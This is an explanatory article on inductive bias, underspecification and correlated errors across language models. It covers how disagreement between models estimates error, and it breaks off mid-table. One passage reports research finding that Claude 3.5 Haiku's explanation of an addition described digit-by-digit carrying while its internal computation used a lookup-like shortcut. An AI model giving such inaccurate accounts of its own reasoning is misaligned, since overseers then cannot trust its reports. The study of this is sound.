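# Inductive bias across language models and what their disagreement says about an answer

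## What an inductive bias is and why equally good models can give different answers

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when its training data fit several. The term comes from machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Bias here does not mean prejudice or error. A learner without such preferences could not predict anything about new cases, because for every rule that fits the examples and gives "yes" on a new case, another rule fits them equally well and gives "no".

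Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are learners of this kind. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well. Developers then usually test the model on held-out examples, which resemble the training data but were not used in training. Such inputs are familiar data (in technical writing, in-distribution), and inputs that differ from them systematically are unfamiliar data (out-of-distribution). Two models can score the same on familiar data while relying on different rules, and then give different answers on unfamiliar data. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the stronger claim that infinitely many functions can match a training set and diverge elsewhere, so inductive biases govern how a model acts in use.

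### A toy example with two cues

Suppose someone gives a learner sixteen short reviews, each with a label. The eight reviews with label 1 praise films, and the eight with label 0 complain about restaurants. The learner could predict the label from sentiment (1 for praise, 0 for complaint) or from topic (1 for films, 0 for restaurants), and either rule would score 100%. More reviews of the same two kinds would not distinguish the rules, but a review that praises a restaurant or complains about a film would.

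| Review | Present in training | Sentiment rule | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a film | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Complains about a restaurant | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Praises a restaurant | no | 1 | 0 |
| Complains about a film | no | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the person who wrote the examples had sentiment in mind. If one model has learned the sentiment rule and another the topic rule, they agree on every familiar review and disagree on every review where the cues conflict, where the topic model is always wrong. Two models that learned the same rule always agree, but two sentiment models are always right, while two topic models are wrong on every conflicting review. An observer who saw only the answers could not tell which pair had learned the intended task. Disagreement is more informative because, with only two labels, it guarantees that one model is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

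The example comes from *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* by Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), who put such reviews into the prompt of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and tested it on reviews where sentiment and topic conflicted. GPT-3 strongly favoured sentiment. This helps a user who wants reviews sorted by sentiment but hinders one who wants them sorted by topic, and the examples in the prompt are compatible with either intention.

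### Where the different rules come from

Underspecification occurs when several rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with an epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and practically the same early curve. Yet under the model's equations, the ten-day infection peaks with about 30% of the population ill at once, and the two-day infection with under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, their arbitrary choice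 of starting value for D changed the forecast.

Language models are neural networks, and training a neural network involves many arbitrary choices. Many of these depend on the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in seed, and their accuracies on familiar images clustered tightly around 75.9%. A set of models like this is called an ensemble when someone compares or combines their outputs.

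Their genetics example shows that models with similar scores on familiar data can perform very differently on other data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from people's DNA, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All did about equally well on the British population that supplied the training data. Their results varied far more on people outside that population, and the rank correlation between the predictors' scores on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

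Learners also systematically favour simple rules. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that matches the intended one on all the training data and takes fewer bits to write down. Suppose the task is to accept strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data contain every string of 0s and 1s up to four digits long, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. The rule "accept only 01 and 0011" fits all the training data and can be shorter than a rule that counts digits, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

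A brittle heuristic is a shortcut that gives right answers on familiar data and fails when some superficial regularity no longer holds. The standard guarantee of learning theory doesn't rule out such shortcuts, because it covers only familiar data. If a learner picks a rule of L bits that fits n randomly drawn examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule's error rate on further examples from the same source is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. A shortcut has a smaller L than the intended rule, so the bound on its error is lower.

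Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts. Two learners with the same network design practised evaluating symbolic expressions. One read the complete written-out working, while the other saw only the sub-problem it was solving at that moment. In one version, whether the answer's position in the working was odd or even always matched the answer during training, and only the learner with the complete working could see this cue. Both scored 100% on familiar data. Once the researchers broke the link, the learner that saw only sub-problems scored 99.7%. The other scored 9.7%, and 90.3% of its answers followed the planted cue. The split is very clear, but hiding a cue from one learner is a much stronger intervention than the usual differences between models.

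Without that intervention, the results are less clear. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several network designs on strings that started with b and contained an even number of a's. Three of the designs (the LSTM, Mamba and the Transformer, which underlies most current language models) finished with almost the same test loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts held-out data. The researchers then supplied openings that began with a, which broke the first rule but still allowed the models to follow the second. The LSTM completed the string with an even number of a's in 86% of cases, Mamba in 59% and the Transformer in 45%, where chance is 50%. However, the three designs already differed on familiar openings, and the Transformer's results varied widely across five seeds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models with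 similar losses can behave differently than that the differences begin only with unfamiliar data.

### Wrong, uncertain, ambiguous and fragile answers

Disagreement between models can have several causes, and discussions of unreliable answers often run together four properties that need separate names.

An answer is wrong if it does not match the correct one. It is uncertain if the model spreads its probability over several answers, or changes its answer when asked again. A model can be confident in a wrong answer. It can also be uncertain when its answers are right, as when a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model's probability is spread over dozens of good replies. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, uses 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one with too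 little information to answer. It grades 16 measures of uncertainty on how well each ranks answers for rejection, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The best measure scored 0.64 on questions with a single right answer, but only 0.39 when any of several answers would do.

Ambiguity is a property of the question. "Who won the championship in 2024?" has no single answer until someone says which championship. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) contrasts this with a clear question about an obscure fact, where the model may lack the knowledge. A system should ask the user what they meant if the question is ambiguous, and hedge or look the fact up if it lacks the knowledge. Different readings of an ambiguous question can also lead to the same answer. The tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied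 floor. In the toy example, the reviews were clear, but the examples left the task ambiguous.

An answer is fragile if a brittle heuristic produced it, and a fragile answer may well be right. The topic model correctly labels praise for a film, and may do so with full confidence, but the heuristic it uses would fail on a restaurant review. That one answer doesn't reveal the problem. Finding it requires changing a detail that should not matter to the solution and checking whether the output changes.

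Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ran this test on physics problems, using algebra software to prove that each change didn't affect the correct answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave that answer fell by a factor of about 2.8 from the smallest floor to the largest. In half of the 140 families of problems tested, the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Such a drop shows that an irrelevant detail affected the model's computation, but not that a heuristic produced the answer.

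Stronger evidence that models can reach right answers by the wrong route comes from deleting what a person would need to answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight language models pairs of sentences and asked whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Then they removed every noun. On MNLI, an older benchmark, models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, which consists of items people wrote to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. Memorised test questions could have explained the gap, so the researchers assembled 368 new items that none of the eight models could have seen. They took sentences from new Wikipedia text, had two other language models write most of the sentences to pair with them, and kept only items whose labels human volunteers confirmed. The pattern held on these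 items, with all eight models keeping more of their advantage on items in MNLI's style than on items without its telltale cues, such as negation words in contradictions. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI, though on a smaller sample.

A model's own explanation is no substitute for such tests. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

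How common fragile answers are depends on the model and the change. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) found in *Fragile Reasoning* that three models changed 28.8% to 45.1% of their answers to mathematics problems after edits that preserved the meaning, such as swapping names or rephrasing numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that stronger models handle surface rewording well. But all four models in the study broke down under conflicting instructions and did poorly on questions with impossible premises, computing an answer instead of flagging the problem.

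### What a second model could add

The hope is that comparing models can expose a fragile answer without anyone having to work out which irrelevant change to the input would alter it. A second model with a different inductive bias may rely on a different shortcut. The two shortcuts would then fail on different inputs, so disagreement between the models would point to a fragile answer.

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) lists AUROC among the usual measures of such warnings. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a random right one, counting ties as half. Perfect warnings get 1 and guessing gets 0.5, and no alarm threshold is needed. In the toy example, we can test the topic model on a mixture of all four kinds of review and use its disagreement with a second model as the warning score. If the second model has the sentiment rule, AUROC is 1,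 because every wrong answer draws disagreement and no right answer does. If the second model also has the topic rule, the two never disagree and AUROC is 0.5. If a topic model instead checks a sentiment model, every alarm is false.

An AUROC figure also depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Mishra and colleagues used it to measure how well probes, small classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity, predict sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than wrong answers. A probe trained only to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly identified the sensitive problems with an AUROC of 0.766, about as well as a probe trained to identify them, at 0.760. Sensitivity and error evidently overlap, but they are not the same, since the probe trained on sensitivity still reached 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that correctness explained.

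Models with the same bias can agree on the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading cue improves the training score. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A model that did not use the ink would have scored worse on the training images, so training favored models that used it, and comparing those models would not have exposed the fault.

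The physics problems show less extreme sharing. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, on 32. Mishra and colleagues stress that only 25 families were sensitive for both, but that is most of Llama's total and more than the 16 expected if the two sets were independent (70 × 32 / 140).

A person can read a film review and decide which answer about it is right. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, notes in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, that many uses of AI already involve tasks that people cannot directly verify. It asks which forms of oversight can withstand correlated errors, meaning errors that fall on the same questions more often than independent errors would. When nobody can check the answer, agreement between models may be some of the only evidence available, but two models with the same wrong rule agree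 as readily as two models with the right one.

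## How shared difficulty links agreement, disagreement and error

How much two models' agreement counts as evidence depends on how often they fail together. Software engineers worked out the basic arithmetic in the 1980s for systems in which a fault could bring down an aircraft or keep a nuclear reactor from shutting down. Some of them proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions run side by side and vote. If each of two versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written versions failed together far more often than expected if failures were independent.

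### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why even teams that never speak to each other should expect this. They treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that a given way of working could produce. Each program either always fails on an input x or never does, so θ(x), the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x, is the share of possible programs that fail on x. It measures how difficult the input is for programs made in that way.

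If two teams work independently, both programs fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Difficulty varies from input to input, so the overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. Writing E for that average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the definition of variance. E[θ] is the failure rate of a typical program, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two programs would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

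Suppose that 90% of inputs have θ = 0.01 and the other 10% have θ = 0.5. A typical program fails on 5.9% of inputs (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5). If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of inputs. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as high, because one program's failure makes it more likely that the input is hard. About 85% of failures occur on the hardest 10% of inputs, so once one program has failed, the other has a 43% chance of failing rather than 5.9%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) makes the same argument about two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

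Programs that rarely fail can still fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A typical program fails on 0.58% of all inputs, and two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate under independence.

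For the same reason, adding voters helps less than it would if failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a typical program fails on two inputs in 10,000. With independent failures, a majority vote of five programs would have a failure rate below one in a billion. With the varying difficulty they assumed, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. If θ is above 0.5 for some inputs, adding voters makes a wrong answer on those inputs more likely.

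### What a different process changes

The reasoning also applies to language models if we treat a training run as the program and a training recipe (the network design, data and training method) as the way of working. θ(x) is then the share of runs, each with its own random seed, that answer question x wrongly.

A recipe's inductive bias shapes θ. In the toy example of film and restaurant reviews, a recipe that always produces the topic rule has θ = 1 wherever the cues conflict and θ = 0 elsewhere, so a hundred runs all fail on the same reviews. If the recipe produced the topic rule in half of its runs and the sentiment rule in the other half, θ would be 0.5 on the conflicting reviews, and a second run would expose half of the first run's mistakes on average. Repeating the recipe doesn't change θ. Making the runs more independent can't remove the variance term either, because Eckhardt and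 Lee's formula already assumes fully independent runs.

Changing the recipe can do more. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose B is as good as A on average but has a different hard tenth. Then 80% of inputs are easy for both, and on the other 20% one process has θ = 0.5 and the other 0.01. The joint failure rate is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.11%. That is less than a third of the independent rate, and less than a twentieth of the rate for two programs from A. The gain shrinks quickly if the hard tenths overlap. If half the inputs in each hard tenth are also in the other, the joint failure rate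 is 1.3%, almost four times the independent rate.

So the second model should come from a process whose models tend to fail on different questions. Changing the inductive bias can achieve this, but changing only the seed can't. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, E[θA θB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. A mixed pair therefore never fails together more often than the average of a pair from A and a pair from B.

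A mixed pair can still do worse than two programs from A if B is a poor process, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn. Suppose B fails on 60% of the tenth of inputs that are hard for A and on 80% of all others. The covariance between the two processes' failure rates is negative, yet a mixed pair fails together on 3.7% of inputs, against 2.5% for two programs from A. They add that in a majority vote among three versions, mixing processes of equal average quality can make the result worse.

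Negative covariance is also hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one only in a second experiment, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Two studies from 2026 replaced the programmers with language models. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification for a missile-launch decision program to five AI coding tools running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. On a million random inputs, there were 429 cases in which at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures came from the same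 geometric error. The specification called for the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs computed the circle passing through all three, which is larger when the triangle is obtuse.

Using different coding tools only sometimes kept programs from failing on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, while 50 had uncorrelated or negatively correlated failures. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. These results come from one specification with a few well-known traps, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks.

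*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure dropped below 30%. These results fit Littlewood and Miller's account and suggest that difficulty functions differ only modestly between models.

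Neither study shows how much of the overlap reflects a shared bias. Both compare joint failures with a baseline that assumes all inputs are equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty alone are enough to raise joint failures above that baseline. Nogueira and colleagues reduce the problem by analysing ordinary tests and edge cases separately, though difficulty can still vary within each group.

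### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Eckhardt and Lee used the term "coincident errors" for any case where two programs fail on the same input, whether their wrong outputs differ or match. Either case can be disastrous in a flight controller. But someone comparing two models' answers will see a disagreement only if the wrong answers differ, because matching wrong answers look the same as two correct ones.

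The distinction disappears on a yes/no question because there is only one wrong answer. Two models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of E[θA] + E[θB] − 2E[θA θB]. The processes from the worked example, where each model is wrong on 5.9% of questions, then compare as follows.

| Pair of models | Both wrong | Disagree | First model's mistakes that the second contradicts | Error rate when they agree |
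|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of A | 2.5% | 6.8% | 57% | 2.7% |
| A and B, hard tenths half shared | 1.3% | 9.2% | 78% | 1.4% |
| Independent failures | 0.35% | 11.1% | 94% | 0.39% |
| A and B, separate hard tenths | 0.11% | 11.6% | 98% | 0.12% |

For models of equal accuracy, then, the pair that disagrees more often is also the pair whose agreement deserves more trust.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so some joint failures become visible. If there are four options and wrong choices spread evenly over the other three, two models that both fail pick the same wrong option a third of the time. Two runs of A would then share a mistake on 0.8% of questions instead of 2.5%. But models that use the same shortcut do not spread their wrong choices evenly. Ron and colleagues counted a program as failing if any of its 241 outputs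 was wrong, so their figures measure how often programs fail together, whether or not they fail on the same output. But each output is either true or false, so two programs that get the same output wrong give the same wrong value for it.

### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

Measuring an error rate normally requires the correct answers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the error rate of image classifiers can often be estimated without them. If two models are each wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, their disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to 2ε, if their mistakes never overlap. In practice, two models trained by the same procedure disagreed at a rate close to ε. The researchers trained 100 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten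 classes. When the networks differed only in their initial weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When they also had separate training images, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

Jiang and colleagues traced this to calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The ensemble's confidence in a class is the share of runs that choose it for a given input. The ensemble is calibrated if, for any share q, the classes chosen by that share of runs are correct in a fraction q of cases.

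Two randomly chosen runs both pick class k with probability q_k², so they disagree on the input with probability 1 − Σq_k². Averaged over inputs, the disagreement rate is E[1 − Σq_k²].

Among inputs on which class k has a given share q_k, a random run picks k with probability q_k, and by calibration k is correct on a fraction q_k of them. The run therefore picks k and is right with probability q_k². Summing over classes and averaging over inputs gives an accuracy of E[Σq_k²], so the error rate is E[1 − Σq_k²], the same as the disagreement rate.

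If 80% of runs answer yes to each of 100 yes/no questions and the ensemble is calibrated, yes is correct for 80 of them. A random run is wrong with probability 0.2 on those 80 and 0.8 on the other 20, so its average error rate is 32%. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 32%. This match applies to the average single run. A majority vote would answer yes every time and be wrong on only 20 questions.

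In Eckhardt and Lee's notation, two runs disagree on yes/no questions at a rate of 2(E[θ] − E[θ²]). This equals the error rate E[θ] only if E[θ²] is half of E[θ], which means that when one run fails, a second must also fail half the time. In the worked example it fails 43% of the time, so disagreement (6.8%) is close to error (5.9%). If failures were independent, disagreement would be nearly double the error rate.

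The equality gives an error rate for a whole set of questions but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Jiang and colleagues note that disagreement exceeds error on a significant fraction of individual inputs and falls below it on another fraction, and these differences happen to balance across the set.

### Mistakes that every run makes

A mistake that all runs share produces no disagreement. In another example with yes/no questions, every run is right on 80% of them, every run is wrong on 10%, and the runs split evenly on the remaining 10%. A typical run is wrong on 15% of the questions (all of the second group and half of the third), but two runs disagree on only 5%, all in the third group. Two thirds of a typical run's errors are on questions that every run gets wrong, so comparing more runs would never reveal them.

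Now suppose the questions become less familiar, and the group that every run gets wrong grows from 10% to 30% of the questions, while the group that every run gets right shrinks by the same amount. The error rate rises from 15% to 35%, but the disagreement rate stays at 5%. Calibration has failed, because the runs are still unanimous on 90% of the questions, but their unanimous answer is now correct 67% of the time, down from 89%.

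Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure the error rate directly. The argument for estimating error from disagreement is therefore circular unless calibration carries over from familiar data. To test whether it does, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on held-out CIFAR-10 images and on a collection that adds pictures of the same classes from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose on both sets, and it was markedly worse on the set with unfamiliar images.

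They also showed that the proof works equally well without an ensemble, using a single model's calibrated probabilities in place of the q_k. Jiang and colleagues' "disagreement" is then the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities, which reflects both the model's ignorance and real ambiguity in the inputs.

The empirical pattern has held up better than its explanation. In Kirsch and Gal's own tests, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, even where calibration was poor. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks already trained on a large general image collection, disagreement approximately matched error in all but three combinations of training and test style. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on calibration and that they have no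 theory of when it will hold.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy on unfamiliar data without assuming that the models are calibrated. Earlier work had found that many models' accuracies on unfamiliar data, plotted against their accuracies on familiar data, often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues plotted agreement between pairs of models in the same way. They found that agreement lay on a line when accuracy did, and not otherwise. For neural networks, the two lines had nearly the same slope a and intercept b.

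Both lines use a rescaled axis. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the relation is:

Φ⁻¹(unfamiliar accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so anyone with several models can estimate a and b from the agreement line and use them to convert a model's known accuracy on familiar data into an estimate of its accuracy on new data. For CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. If a model has 95% accuracy on familiar images, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, and the line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

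A refined version of this method estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when the raw agreement rate was used as the estimate. On satellite images the errors were 1.3 and 9.0 points. The method did less well on images of cancer tissue from new hospitals, where models that were equally accurate on familiar data differed widely in accuracy. There the line explained only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy, and the average error was 5.5 points. The agreement points were scattered too, so a user could have seen the problem without knowing any correct answers.

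*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the test to models pretrained on large general datasets. For image models on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the line method had an average percentage error of 5.4%, against 17.4% for raw agreement. Language models fine-tuned for question answering also fell on a common line, even though their base models had learned from different collections of text. The paper suggests that this is because those collections were much more alike than the datasets used to train the image models.

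The method still relies on agreement falling when accuracy falls, but a shortcut shared by all the models would keep agreement high even as accuracy fell. Suppose every model in the toy example follows the topic rule except for random slips on 5% of reviews. On reviews where the cues conflict, the models would agree as often as before, so the agreement line would predict 95% accuracy when the true figure was 5%.

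## Measuring inductive bias by how a model extends ambiguous examples

Comparing models' answers on new data can't reveal a shortcut that all the models share. To find out which rule a model tends to follow, researchers give it examples that fit several rules, then test it on inputs where those rules conflict, as with the film and restaurant reviews. Studies differ in how the model gets the examples (in a prompt, through further training, or as its only training data) and in what researchers compute from its answers.

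### Categories learned inside a prompt

The simplest version of this test requires only a prompt. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and a Claude model using photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours. In one task, the prompt shows a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asks for the name of a yellow cube. Answering "dax" extends the names by shape, and answering "fep" extends them by colour. In the text version, descriptions such as "a green cube" replace the photographs.

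The score is the share of shape-based answers minus the share of colour-based ones. A model that answers by shape 70% of the time and by colour 30% scores 0.4, and a model with no preference scores 0.

Allen and colleagues used the same score for two other tasks. In one, three blocks of the same shape and colour share a made-up name, and the model decides whether the name also fits a block that matches only in shape or only in colour. In the other, the model picks the odd one out from a set in which one block has a unique shape and another has a unique colour.

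Overall, the models favoured shape, as people do from an early age, and usually more strongly when given photographs than when given descriptions. In the odd-one-out task, however, Claude and GPT-4o favoured shape more when given descriptions, although this reversal was statistically significant only for Claude. The models also leaned more towards colour when the description mentioned it first, as in "an object that has color red and shape cube". Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the order as a hint, because people often mention the most useful feature first.

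A model's bias can therefore depend on how the examples are presented, and even on the number of blocks. When the odd-one-out task used three blocks instead of four to six, Gemini favoured shape more strongly and the difference between images and text reversed. The researchers found no explanation for either change. Different behaviours can also produce the same score. When Claude and GPT-4o read descriptions in the single-category task, they never extended the name to a new block, which gives a score of 0, the same as extending it equally often by shape and by colour.

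### How much evidence overcomes a preference

A model's choice between two cues doesn't show how hard that preference would be to change. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured this on an earlier generation of language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They started from the puzzle of why BERT, a 2018 model from Google, relied on word overlap even though it had the information it needed. After training on pairs of sentences, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet small classifiers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy.

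Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities determine whether a model uses a target feature, which always determines the correct label, or a shortcut feature that usually accompanies it in training. The first is the evidence against the shortcut, meaning the share of training examples that contain the shortcut without the target. The second is extractability, or how easily the model can learn to detect each feature.

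To measure extractability, the researchers train a classifier to detect the feature in a small block of examples. They use its predictions to encode the labels of the next block, which takes few bits if the predictions are confident and correct. Then they add that block to the training data and repeat. The total number of bits is the feature's minimum description length (MDL), and it is small for a feature that the classifier learns quickly. The relative extractability of the target is:

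MDL(s) / MDL(t)

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to detect than the shortcut.

The first test used sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the shortcut. When the target was the presence of a 1, the ratio was about 1.25, and a small network learned the target when only 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the ratio was 0.001, and the network failed to learn the target even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

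The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on 20 pairs of a grammatical rule and a shortcut. In one pair, the target was a verb that agrees with its subject and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the shortcut but not the target. For each pair, they found the smallest share of such counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect. The rank correlation between that share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models generally needed fewer counterexamples when the grammatical rule was easier to detect. When the rule was easier to detect than the shortcut, models could learn it without any counterexamples.

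Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations don't show that extractability causes the preference. They suggest testing this by first giving a model extra training that makes a feature easier to detect, then checking whether the preference changes.

### Keeping one rule when another is broken

Rule extrapolation is a learner's ability to keep following one rule when the input has broken another. In the earlier experiment with even numbers of a's, the network designs already differed on familiar openings. Mészáros and colleagues avoided that problem by using a language in which each string is some a's followed by the same number of b's. The opening bbaab breaks the rule that a's come first, but a learner can still make the numbers equal by adding one a.

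The LSTM, Mamba and the Transformer all followed both rules perfectly on familiar openings. On openings that broke the order rule, the Transformer made the numbers equal in 66% of cases, the LSTM in 38% and Mamba in 30%, compared with 15% by chance. The LSTM's results varied too much between seeds to separate it clearly from Mamba.

The ranking doesn't hold for every language. Across six languages, the LSTM did best on the two in the simplest class, and the Transformer did best or nearly best on the other four. These results come from generating strings by always taking the most probable next symbol. When the researchers instead sampled each symbol from the model's probabilities, the LSTM came out ahead.

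Making the numbers equal isn't strictly correct either, because the training data contain nothing about how to continue bbaab. Mészáros and colleagues therefore describe an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of the data and averages their predictions:

P(next symbol | opening, data) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(next symbol | opening), with wᵢ proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) · Pᵢ(data)

Kᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements explanation i. Simple explanations therefore start with more weight, and those that fit the data well gain more. In the standard theory behind this formula, the starting weights stop mattering as data accumulate. But they matter however much data the learner has when it must continue an opening that the training source could never produce, such as bbaab, because two explanations can agree on every training string and still continue that opening differently.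 The formula defines good behaviour, but it can't be used as a test because no program can compute K in general.

### The inductive bias probe

The tests so far all compare a few features or rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a model's bias follows a whole "world model", a description of a situation in terms of underlying states. In the paper's simplest example, a piece moves along a line of five positions. The model reads a list of moves, and the state is where the piece ends up. From the first position, "right, right, left" and "right" lead to the same state.

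The researchers assigned 0 or 1 to each state at random and labelled 100 lists of moves accordingly. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on this small dataset and recorded its predictions for other lists. After doing this for 100 such datasets, each with its own copy, they computed two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. Both are necessary, because a model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but can't distinguish between states. The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The probe doesn't grade individual predictions as right or wrong, because a small dataset leaves several valid ways to fill in the rest.

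They applied it to five network designs trained to predict moves on the line or in the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. After training, each network's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello.

| Network | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
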